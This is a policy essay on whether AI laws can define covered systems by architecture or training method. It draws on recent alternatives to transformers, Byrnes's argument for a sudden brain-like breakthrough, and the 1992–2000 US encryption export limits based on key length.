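A diffusion language model drafts a whole passage at once. It starts with every token hidden, guesses them all, keeps the guesses it is most confident about, and repeats. It might write 200 tokens in 20 steps, where an ordinary model needs 200, though each step takes more computation because it recalculates the whole passage. To train one, developers hide a random share of the tokens in a text and use gradients to improve the network's guesses.

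Researchers first applied this kind of diffusion to text in 2021. In February 2025 a Chinese team released LLaDA, which had eight billion parameters and performed about as well as a Meta model of the same size. That month the American start-up Inception launched Mercury Coder, which could write more than 1,000 tokens a second. Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion in May 2025, but it performed only about as well as one of the company's small, cheap models. Inception's Mercury 2, released in February 2026, can reason before it answers, and the company markets it mainly for its speed.

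No diffusion model is known to have reached the frontier. Every model that set a new record on Epoch AI's capability index between March 2025 and March 2026 came from OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI classes them all as reasoning models, and neither company presented any of them as a diffusion model.

Most diffusion language models use a transformer but change how it is trained and the order in which it generates words. A ban on transformers would therefore cover them, while a ban on "next-word prediction" would not. Hybrid models predict the next word but might not count as transformers, so a ban on transformers might miss them.

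### Networks joined to proof checkers

Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a neurosymbolic system, in January 2024. Its hand-written program derives every conclusion it can from a geometry problem. If the program gets stuck, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the program tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with ten for the best earlier program.

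AlphaProof followed in July 2024. Its network proposes steps in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every line of a proof, and reinforcement learning rewards the network for proofs that pass the check. Together with an improved AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. OpenAI had published GPT-f, an early theorem prover built on a language model, in September 2020, so this approach took about 46 months to reach the front of its field. All these systems use gradients to train their networks, but not their checkers.

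General-purpose models soon caught up with the specialised systems. At the 2025 Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google solved five problems in ordinary prose without a proof checker. Proof checkers then came back into use as tools for general models. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. A law that named neurosymbolic systems would have to specify whether a chatbot with access to Lean counts as one. If it does, anyone could create a regulated system by installing Lean, which is free software.

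### Brain-inspired systems

Units in an ordinary network pass numbers to one another all the time. In a spiking network, each unit adds up its input and sends a brief pulse only when the total crosses a threshold, much as neurons do. Suppose a unit receives 0.4 at every step, keeps 90 per cent of its previous total, and fires at 1. Its total goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.084, so it fires on the third step and resets. Silent units use little energy on suitable chips.

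In a spiking network, a pulse either happens or doesn't, so a small change in a parameter usually has no effect and the true gradient is zero. Researchers get around this by treating the threshold as a smooth slope during training. A ban on gradient-based training would probably still cover networks trained this way, although a company might argue that these are not real gradients. Spiking networks go back decades, but SpikeGPT, one of the first to generate language, appeared only in February 2023. In September 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, with versions of 7 and 76 billion parameters. Its developers converted it from an existing transformer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. No spiking model is known to have come close to the frontier.

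The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) attracted far more attention. Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published it in June 2025 and said its design was inspired by how the brain works at several speeds. HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. After each burst of work, it produces an answer and a score used to decide whether to stop. If it continues, an outer loop feeds the unfinished answer back in for another burst. With only 27 million parameters, HRM reportedly scored 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another.

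ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, then tested where the score came from and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 per cent on hidden puzzles, which is impressive for its size, but only 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM, and the two scored the same when limited to a single pass through the outer loop.

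The outer loop made a much bigger difference. Allowing one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

HRM was also trained on the worked examples that come with the test puzzles, though not on the puzzles' answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31 per cent. HRM identifies each puzzle by a label used in training, so it cannot attempt an unfamiliar puzzle without more training.

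The Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller successor, has the same limitation. It replaced the two modules with a single network of about seven million parameters and, according to ARC Prize, scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at a cost the organisation put at 20 cents a puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) finds that voting among 1,000 attempts added almost 11 points to the small model's score, and that giving it a blank or random label reduced its accuracy to zero.

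Both models are trained using gradients. If regulators had added "hierarchical brain-inspired architectures" to a list of banned methods in the summer of 2025, they would have named the part that mattered least and left out the important loop, which can also be used around an ordinary transformer.

### Two readings of the record

| Approach | First paper | First system competitive with the best | Months between | Trained by gradients? |
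|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | October 2018 (BERT) | 16 | Yes |
| State-space models, in hybrids | October 2021 | Early 2025 (Hunyuan TurboS) | About 40 | Yes |
| Diffusion language models | 2021 | None known | – | Yes |
| Language models with proof checkers | September 2020 | July 2024 (AlphaProof, in mathematics) | 46 | Yes, except the checker |
| Spiking language models | February 2023 | None known | – | Yes, with approximate gradients |
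| HRM | June 2025 | None known | – | Yes |

Every approach in the table trains a neural network by gradients, so a ban on gradient-based training written in 2017 would still cover all of them. Evolutionary training comes closest to an exception, since it can rival reinforcement learning on small models, but it has not produced a frontier model. The ban's continued coverage is the best evidence that drafters can write a durable ban based on method. However, it would last because it is broad, so it would need a threshold to exempt harmless software, as would a ban on adjusting systems by scored outcomes.

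Within the class, methods change much faster. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of its reasoning model o1, on 12 September 2024. The dates and capability scores in Epoch AI's data show how soon OpenAI's rivals had their own reasoning models.

| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1-preview | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 135.2 |
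| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 21 January 2025 | 131 | 135.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.6 |

Google had previewed an earlier version of its model in December, so its actual delay was shorter. All three rivals scored at least as high as o1-preview, although OpenAI had published little about how it trained the model. A list of dangerous methods drawn up in August 2024 could easily have omitted the method used to train o1-preview, and six months later four companies would have been using it.

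STaR, a method in which a model trains on its own successful reasoning, dates from March 2022, about 30 months before a product used the idea in 2024. The approach was common about five months later, so people who waited for a product had much less warning than those who read the research papers.

Deep learning followed a more extreme version of this pattern. Researchers had known since the 1980s how to train networks with several layers using gradients, but for much of that time other methods did better. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the main image recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 for the runner-up. Within about two years nearly all the leading entries used similar networks. A legislature in 2011 could have thought the methods that AlexNet displaced were permanent, just as deep learning looks permanent now, 14 years after AlexNet.

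### Byrnes's argument for a sudden change

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the next change of dominant architecture will be far more dangerous. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects a kind of AI modelled on the brain's learning algorithm to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent with very little work. He guesses that this is 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes's argument starts from the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and evolution has changed little since the ancestors we share with chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found. He thinks language models lack it and make up for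 this with huge amounts of computation and engineering. As evidence that they lack it, he pointed out in 2025 that no AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

He then argues that the missing algorithm would need little hardware. Different learning algorithms can get very different results from the same computation, as older recurrent networks and transformers already do. He guesses, based on his estimate of what the brain calculates, that a system with human ability and speed could run on one gaming graphics card, and could even train on it from scratch. That would be a thousandth of the computation developers were using for language models in 2022. He thinks that once the new approach did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of work. The AI 2027 scenario, which assumes that language models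 keep improving, estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years.

If he is right about the hardware, the limits in MIRI's treaty proposals would fail. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10^21, a quarter of the level at which MIRI would require approval. The largest cluster MIRI would leave unmonitored, 16 H100 chips, could perform that many operations in under two days at full speed. A single gaming card with a hundredth of the cluster's speed would take six months.

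The research restrictions might not help much either. Byrnes expects the new approach to be a form of machine learning, in which case the treaty draft's clause on "paradigms beyond machine learning" would not apply. The clause on frontier methods might not apply until someone had built a frontier system with the new method. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups or individuals could train such a system, and that stopping people from experimenting with small models and publishing the results is "a hell of an ask".

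He also thinks campaigns against language models could make matters worse. Researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can present themselves as the campaigners' allies by saying their work makes AI more controllable or easier to interpret, and he thinks most of them sincerely believe this. A ban that named language models would give these researchers a legal advantage as well as a rhetorical one.

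### How strong the replies are

A natural objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now if it existed. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but says that they happen. For example, people put wheels on suitcases surprisingly late. He also suggests that a hard problem can still have a simple solution, and mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had solved despite a $1 million prize.

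That example now partly undercuts his argument. A language model found the proof in 2026, so the kind of system he considers a dead end can make discoveries that people had failed to make for over 150 years. This doesn't refute him, because proving a theorem is different from running a company for years without help. But he also wrote that language models would not scale to superintelligence with any amount of reinforcement learning or scaffolding, and that the world would soon find this out, and so far the evidence points the other way.

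A better objection is that the algorithm may exist but need not arrive suddenly. The main ideas behind language models would fit into a few dozen pages, yet turning them into today's systems took years of work. An incomplete version of a brain-like algorithm would presumably also do something useful, attract money and give regulators some warning. Byrnes replies that it would look impressive only when it was nearly finished. AlexNet gives him some support, because neural networks looked second-rate until shortly before they became dominant. However, AlexNet was a very long way from superintelligence, and work to close that gap has taken far more than 30 person-years.

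The alternatives to the transformer also provide some evidence against Byrnes. State-space models, hybrids and other recurrent networks have only roughly matched it, which suggests that scale and data matter more than architecture. Byrnes could answer that these designs all share the same basic approach and so might share its limits. The record of language models can't show what an unknown algorithm would do.

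His computing estimate is the most important claim for a drafter and also the least tested. Some people estimate that a human brain performs around 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. A training run of that size would require approval under MIRI's limits, but a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could finish it in about seven months. The treaty therefore has an enforcement problem even at this less alarming figure.

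### Faster progress within the paradigm

By several measures, AI is improving faster than before, but this does not necessarily mean that a new paradigm has arrived or soon will. According to Epoch AI, the pace of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024. Six months later, the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, started growing 40 per cent faster.

Epoch AI finds that three of four measures accelerated around this time, as laboratories turned to reasoning models. The fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This may be because laboratories had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of problem. A new, more general algorithm would more likely have sped up progress on all four measures.

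OpenAI's loss record shows an acceleration at a different time. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured these losses on text from its own codebase that the models had not seen. For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would need less than seven months to reduce loss by as much as it did in the previous four years.

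GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with similar losses, and Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. Capability gains therefore sped up in 2024 while pretraining barely improved, and pretraining gains sped up two years later. A regulator tracking only capability or only pretraining would have missed a major change.

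The recent fall in loss may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, cites reports that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. On this view, OpenAI fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power it already had. gw is not certain of this but treats it as the default explanation. The measurement could also be at fault. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

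Even if the acceleration is real, it would be weak evidence of a new architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of selected model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, while better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. They also think the main value of new designs was to make larger training runs possible. Still, a company can make rapid progress by filtering its text better, and a definition based on architecture would not cover that change.

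Faster progress can also make it harder for a rival architecture to catch up. Suppose a new design needs a third of the computation of the best existing one, but takes 18 months to scale up. If the existing design becomes three times as efficient each year, after 18 months it will have improved by a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5.2, and the new design will be behind. Patel and Han find that gains from data and from model design are mostly independent, so the new design's developers can use some of those improvements, especially better data, but they would have to reproduce the rest.

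A new method could still explain the figures. OpenAI has not published the designs of its 2026 models, and a loss curve would look the same whether the improvement came from better data or a better architecture.

### Whether AI will shorten the delays

AI might find and develop new architectures faster than people have. Byrnes expected language models to be helpful research tools, but not fundamentally different from earlier tools such as programming libraries. If Cotra is even roughly right that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, Byrnes underestimated language models.

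The blogger nostalgebraist questions the evidence for this in a recent addition to a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic each had one speedup, in which their models began to improve about twice as fast. OpenAI's came in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. People attribute the first to reinforcement learning for reasoning and the second to AI doing research, but the second could be the same method reaching Anthropic later. METR credits AI with most of Anthropic's current acceleration, largely on redacted evidence. If nostalgebraist is right, reasoning models spread more slowly than the release dates suggest, because Anthropic had one within 165 days of o1-preview but took about a year to get the full benefit.

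A large gain in researchers' productivity would shorten some stages more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers spent 30 of the 40 months between S4 and the first competitive hybrid on ideas, code and small tests, and the other 10 on large training runs and waiting for chips. If AI made the first part ten times as fast, the total would fall only to 13 months, and even infinitely fast researchers would still need 10. That minimum would not apply to an approach that needed only a gaming card, as Byrnes predicts.

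Automated research may improve the existing paradigm first. Patel and Han cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. But Lorica reports that OpenAI's Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Those breakthroughs could include new architectures, and a laboratory would have little reason to publish them. Drafters would then lose the years of warning they have so far had from research papers.

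### The time a law takes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its first prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. California's SB 53 took much less time, coming into effect a year after it was introduced in January 2025.

| Interval | Months |
|---|---|
| o1-preview to Anthropic's first reasoning model | 5 |
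| SB 53, from introduction to effect | 12 |
| STaR to o1-preview | 30 |
| First S4 paper to a competitive hybrid | About 40 |
| AI Act, from proposal to first prohibitions | 45 |
| GPT-f to AlphaProof | 46 |
| AI Act, from proposal to duties for general-purpose models | 51 |

If the Commission's 2021 proposal had included a fixed list of every architecture published by then, the list would have been 51 months old when the law's duties for general-purpose models began. If a new architecture takes 40 months to go from first paper to competitive system, any that appeared in the first 11 months after the proposal could have reached the frontier before those duties applied. S4 appeared six months after the proposal, and Tencent's hybrid came out in early 2025, several months before the duties began.

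A law that takes 12 months to pass does better. An architecture that takes 40 months from publication to reach the frontier could arrive during the law's passage only if it was published at least 28 months before the bill, so the drafters could have read about it. Even this law would have been too slow for reasoning models, which went from one company to four in less than six months.

If a statute takes 51 months to start applying and legislators want it to work for ten years after that, its definitions must hold for 171 months, more than four times as long as state-space models took to become competitive. Gradient-trained networks have led image recognition for about 170 months, since AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in the autumn of 2012. The transformer is 114 months old, and some hybrid models already replace most of its attention layers.

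## Encryption export controls defined by key length

From 1992 to 2000, the United States decided which encryption software its companies could freely sell abroad mainly by the number of bits in the key. Officials wanted American intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign messages, which is easier when keys are short. The limit started at 40 bits, rose to 56 and then largely disappeared. Laws on frontier AI are too recent to have gone through a similar cycle, but the documents on the encryption limit are public, from the first deal to the final rule.

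### Keys and brute force

A cipher is a procedure that uses a key, a secret string of ones and zeros, to turn a readable message into apparent nonsense. Anyone who has the key can reverse the process. A 2-bit key has four possible values: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each additional bit can be either 0 or 1, which doubles the number of possible values, so a key of n bits has 2^n.

An eavesdropper can simply try them all, which cryptographers call brute force. The fastest machine that anyone had publicly built by the summer of 1998 tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, a complete search takes

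2^40 ÷ 90 billion ≈ 12 seconds for a 40-bit key, and

2^56 ÷ 90 billion ≈ 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, for a 56-bit key.

On average the right key turns up halfway through, so the typical times are about six seconds and four and a half days.

Encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one, as Blaze, Diffie and colleagues explained in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996). Companies therefore had no good technical reason to sell 40-bit encryption, and sold it because they could export it.

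### The 40-bit agreement

American law had long treated encryption as a munition. An exporter needed a State Department licence that named the customer, which was impractical for a company selling software through shops. According to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), the Bush administration agreed with the Software Publishers Association on 17 July 1992 to loosen these controls. Mass-market programs could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if they used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. RSA Data Security owned both ciphers and kept their designs secret.

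The export rule specified particular ciphers as well as a key length. Officials generally approved other ciphers with 40-bit keys too, but only product by product, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested.

The conditions were meant to block several ways around the limit. A program was not allowed to pass the same data through both ciphers, because repeated encryption can add strength. With three passes and three separate 40-bit keys, the best general attack still takes about 2^80 steps. The program also had to prevent users from replacing the cipher or lengthening the key. To check compliance, the State Department supplied a test message and a key, and the company had to return the correct encrypted text.

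Officials even controlled programs that contained no encryption but had an interface for adding it. The regulations did not mention such programs, and companies disliked having to follow an unwritten rule. The Sanders-Casar bill addresses a similar problem by explicitly covering AI that somebody could easily modify to meet its definition.

The National Research Council found no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought the figure was probably a political compromise. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, doubt that it pleased either side. A personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month, which was too soon for a company protecting its product plans. But intelligence agencies had to decide in a fraction of a second whether an intercepted message was worth recording, and even weak encryption would interfere with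 that if enough people used it. Garfinkel, in *NSA allows encryption*, reported that critics at the time considered 40 bits inadequate.

The government exempted some products from the limit because it accepted that their uses were worth protecting. Software for banking transactions could have keys of any length, and so could software that only checked who had sent a message.

Lotus gave its customers longer keys without making them harder for American intelligence to break. Washington Technology's *Lotus Breaks Cryptography Coalition* (1996) describes the arrangement for Notes, the company's email and document software. The export version had 64-bit keys, but Lotus agreed to reveal 24 of the bits to the US government, so American agencies had to search for only the other 40. A commercial spy or a foreign government had to search for all 64, which took 2^24, or about 17 million, times as long.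 The longer keys gave customers no extra protection against American spying.

### How the numbers aged

In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of INRIA, a French research institute, broke the 40-bit encryption on an order form sent to Netscape's online shop. It took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 a student at MIT did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer.

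In a report published that month, Blaze and six other cryptographers and computer scientists calculated how long it would take attackers with different budgets to find a key. Some attackers would use programmable chips, which anyone could buy, and richer ones could have custom chips made.

| Budget | Hardware | Average time for a 40-bit key | Average time for a 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | One programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years |
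| $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000 | Programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use, and 90 for new systems whose secrets had to last 20 years. The higher figure relied on Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power for a given price doubles every 18 months. Each doubling cancels out one bit, and 20 years contain about 13 doublings, which the paper rounded up to 14. By the same rule, the cost of breaking a 56-bit key would take 24 years to fall to the initial cost of breaking a 40-bit key. A legislature could therefore estimate roughly how long a key-length limit would last, which nobody can do for a definition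 based on architecture.

Later in 1996, the National Research Council recommended that products using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher the government had adopted in 1977, be easy to export. Tech Monitor reported that the council also wanted the limit to rise periodically as technology improved.

Vice President Al Gore announced on 1 October 1996 that the government would let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop others with key recovery, in which a trusted party can retrieve the key for the user or the police. Products with key recovery would face no limit on key length, according to the announcement published by IEEE (1996). Officials evidently found a 128-bit key they could obtain more acceptable than a 56-bit key they would have to search for. Key length was a proxy for access, and the government was willing to drop the limit when it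 could secure access directly.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put this policy into effect on 30 December. Companies had to submit a business plan for key recovery and show progress every six months, and the concession would expire after two years. Companies that made no such commitment could still use the ordinary 40-bit category.

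Twenty-nine days later, Goldberg (1997) announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had broken a message encrypted with a key in that category, 40 bits long, in just under three and a half hours. RSA Data Security had offered $1,000 to anyone who could decrypt the message, which read "This is why you should use a longer key". Goldberg was a graduate student at Berkeley, and The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US* reports that he linked 250 idle workstations, which together tested 100 billion keys an hour. A full search would have taken 11 hours, so he found the key about a third of the way through.

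Officials still maintained that 56-bit DES was hard to break. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine to disprove this. It cost less than $250,000 and consisted of an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips. In July 1998 it found a DES key in 56 hours, testing more than 88 billion keys a second. At that rate it would have tested about 1.8 × 10^16 keys, a quarter of the total, so finding the key that soon took some luck.

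The machine was also much slower than Blaze and colleagues had predicted. They expected $300,000 worth of custom chips to take three hours on average, but EFF's machine would have needed over four days. However, Rambus' *des key search* notes that most of the money went on one-time research and design. A second machine would therefore have been far cheaper. The following January, the machine and nearly 100,000 volunteers' computers found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

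By then the government was relaxing the limits. On 31 December 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) dropped the requirement for key-recovery plans for 56-bit products. It also allowed exports with keys of any length to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and, in many countries, to insurers, hospitals and online shops.

Earlier that month the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, had agreed to free mass-market products with keys up to 64 bits. Blaze and colleagues had recommended 75 bits for immediate use almost three years earlier, and trying every 64-bit key takes about 2,000 times less work than trying every 75-bit key. Diffie and Landau call the agreement a coup for the Clinton administration, because it implied that countries would control products with longer keys. The success did not last, because European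 governments became keener on strong encryption as Europeans learned more about Echelon, an American-led network for intercepting communications, and suspected it of commercial spying.

On 14 January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* largely ended export limits based on key length. After a technical review, companies could export products with keys of any length to private customers anywhere except seven embargoed countries. They could lengthen the keys in products already reviewed if they certified that nothing else about the encryption had changed. Officials now mainly considered who the customer was and how widely the product sold, and most non-retail sales to foreign governments still needed a licence.

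The 40-bit limit stood unchanged for 53 months before the first conditional increase. The executive branch set the limit and could change it by issuing a new rule, so slow legislation cannot explain the delay. Many officials preferred foreigners to have weak encryption, even after students could break it. The emergency procedure in MIRI's treaty draft would let an agency change a technical limit in days, but speed would not help if the governments in charge wanted to keep the outdated limit.

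### Better algorithms and new categories

Moore's law makes a key-length limit outdated gradually, but a better algorithm can do so suddenly. The export rules' limit on public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key, was vulnerable to this. RSA, the best-known version, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. The 1992 and 1996 rules allowed RSA numbers of up to 512 bits for exchanging the keys of 40-bit products.

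In *Security of E-commerce threatened by 512-bit number factorization*, CWI, a Dutch institute for mathematics and computer science, announced in 1999 that researchers had factored a 512-bit number. Twenty-five years earlier, experts had estimated that this would take more than 50 billion years of computing. It took about 35 years of computing time, spread over some 300 machines, which is about 1.4 billion times less than the estimate. Moore's law would account for a factor of about 100,000 over 25 years, leaving a factor of roughly 14,000 for better algorithms, assuming the original estimate was sound. Better algorithms can undermine limits on AI training computation in the same way.

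In these cases, key length was still the right thing to measure, and only the limit needed updating. A new technique can make key length itself a misleading measure. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which mathematicians proposed in 1985, does the same job as RSA but depends on a mathematical problem for which nobody has found shortcuts as good as those for factoring. The best general attack on an n-bit curve takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Breaking a 512-bit curve would therefore take about 2^256 steps, far more than anyone could ever perform, whereas researchers could factor a 512-bit RSA number with ordinary computers.

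The Bureau of Export Administration's 1996 rule set a 512-bit ceiling for all public-key algorithms. Read literally, the rule would have allowed a 512-bit elliptic curve. An exporter would have gained little, since the messages themselves still had 40-bit keys, but the ceiling no longer limited strength as its drafters intended. The 2000 rule set a separate 112-bit threshold for elliptic curves. An attack on a 112-bit curve takes about 2^56 steps, the same as a search for a DES key.

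Drafters had to add entries again for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves, so cryptographers have turned to other problems, such as finding short paths through a grid with hundreds of dimensions. The Wassenaar countries agreed in December 2018 to add three families of these methods, and the United States followed in May 2019. One of the three dates from 1978, 40 years before the countries listed it. The omission probably mattered little, because post-quantum methods are usually used to share the key for an ordinary cipher, which the controls already covered.

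The new entries name three types of mathematical problem and give no key length, but they have also become outdated. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke the leading method based on one of these types in about an hour on a single processor core. Regulators had controlled this type of encryption for its strength, but its best-known example turned out to be weak. An AI agency that listed promising new architectures early would sometimes make the same mistake, as it would have with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in 2025.

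### Chaffing and winnowing

In March 1998 Ronald Rivest, an MIT cryptographer and one of the inventors of RSA, described a way to keep messages secret without encrypting them. *Chaffing and Winnowing* (Rivest, 1998) takes its name from separating grain from its husks. The method relies on message authentication codes, short numbers that prove who sent a message. The sender calculates the code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it with the same key. A program that only authenticated messages was free to export because it left them readable.

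Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the bits 1 and 0. She sends two numbered packets, each holding one bit and a valid code. Somebody then adds a decoy for each packet, with the same number, the opposite bit and a random code. An eavesdropper sees

packet 1: bit 0, code 351216
packet 1: bit 1, code 895634
packet 2: bit 0, code 452412
packet 2: bit 1, code 534981

and cannot tell which packets are real. Bob checks the codes, finds that only the second and third are valid, and reads 1, 0. His software would discard packets with bad codes anyway. With a 64-bit code, a random guess has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being valid.

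In this simple version, the sender transmits about 200 bits for every bit of the message, because each packet takes up about 100 bits and needs a decoy. Rivest also described an efficient version, in which Alice first mixes the message so thoroughly that nobody can recover any of it without all the blocks, and then sends it in blocks of 1,024 bits. An eavesdropper would have to pick out exactly the right set of blocks, so a long message needs relatively few decoys. The mixing uses no key, and anyone who has all the real blocks can undo it.

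Adding the decoys requires no secret either. Alice's internet provider could do it without her knowledge, making her messages to Bob secret even though neither of them had encrypted anything. The police could ask for the authentication key, but anyone who had it could also forge messages. Rivest considered that an unacceptable risk, because computers use authentication codes to determine which commands to carry out. He concluded that regulating encryption left two other ways to keep messages secret, this one and steganography, which hides a message inside something innocent such as a photograph. Markoff (1998), in *New Method To Veil Data Could Upstage Export Policy*, reported the technique as a possible way round the export rules.

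It is less clear whether the technique would have worked legally. The Bureau of Export Administration exempted equipment that calculated authentication codes and did not otherwise allow encryption. But its definition of encryption software included programs that provide "confidentiality of information", whatever method they use. A single program that added both the codes and the decoys would probably have met that definition, and Rivest conceded that a broad enough definition of encryption would include his technique. Separate programs would have been harder to control, because Alice's program only authenticated messages and her provider's program only produced random packets.

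Two companies could divide the work in the same way to get around a ban on adjusting AI systems by scored outcomes. A ban that defined the result, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for toxic chemicals, would make it easier for a court to treat the two steps as one. The court would still need evidence that the two parties were working together. In Rivest's example there might be no such evidence, because the provider could have acted alone.

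Chaffing never became a common way to protect messages. Encryption was more convenient, and within two years companies could export it at almost any strength. Chaffing shows that a method-based rule can have a gap, but not how many people would have used that gap if the controls had stayed.

### How well the controls worked

According to the National Research Council, senior intelligence officials knew that encryption would eventually spread and wanted the controls to delay it. The controls also let them examine new products, because a company had to explain how its encryption worked before selling a product abroad.

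By that standard, the policy had some success. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign vendors offered ordinary office software with strong encryption built in. Critics could cite the 1,181 encryption products that Trusted Information Systems, a US security company, had found worldwide by March 1996, but many were separate programs, which people were less likely to use because they had to install and run them themselves. The National Research Council reviewed product literature for several foreign products and found serious weaknesses. One British program accepted keys one character long.

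The evidence that the controls delayed the spread of encryption abroad is imperfect. Few people used encryption inside the United States either, where it was legal at any strength, so some of the slow uptake abroad must have come from lack of interest. The controls also did little about the most important targets, the major powers, which designed their own ciphers. Some of them already used encryption that American agencies could not break.

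The export controls affected Americans as well. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the one with weak encryption everywhere. Netscape offered a strong version of its browser in American shops, but far more Americans downloaded the weak one because it was easier to get. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to value this effect at least as much as the effect abroad, since Congress would probably never have passed a law restricting encryption at home.

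They conclude that American policy prevented the widespread use of cryptography for 40 of its 50 years. For most of that time, the government required a licence for nearly everything rather than relying on key length, and few private companies wanted encryption. The numerical limits date from the last eight years, when the policy was failing. These limits may have made the retreat slower and more orderly, and the National Research Council itself favoured keeping some controls to "buy time" for the agencies to adapt.

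### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

In the 1990s, websites had to support export versions of web encryption software, which used weak ciphers, to serve customers abroad. They no longer needed to after 2000, but many administrators left the weak ciphers enabled. This seemed harmless because modern browsers did not request them.

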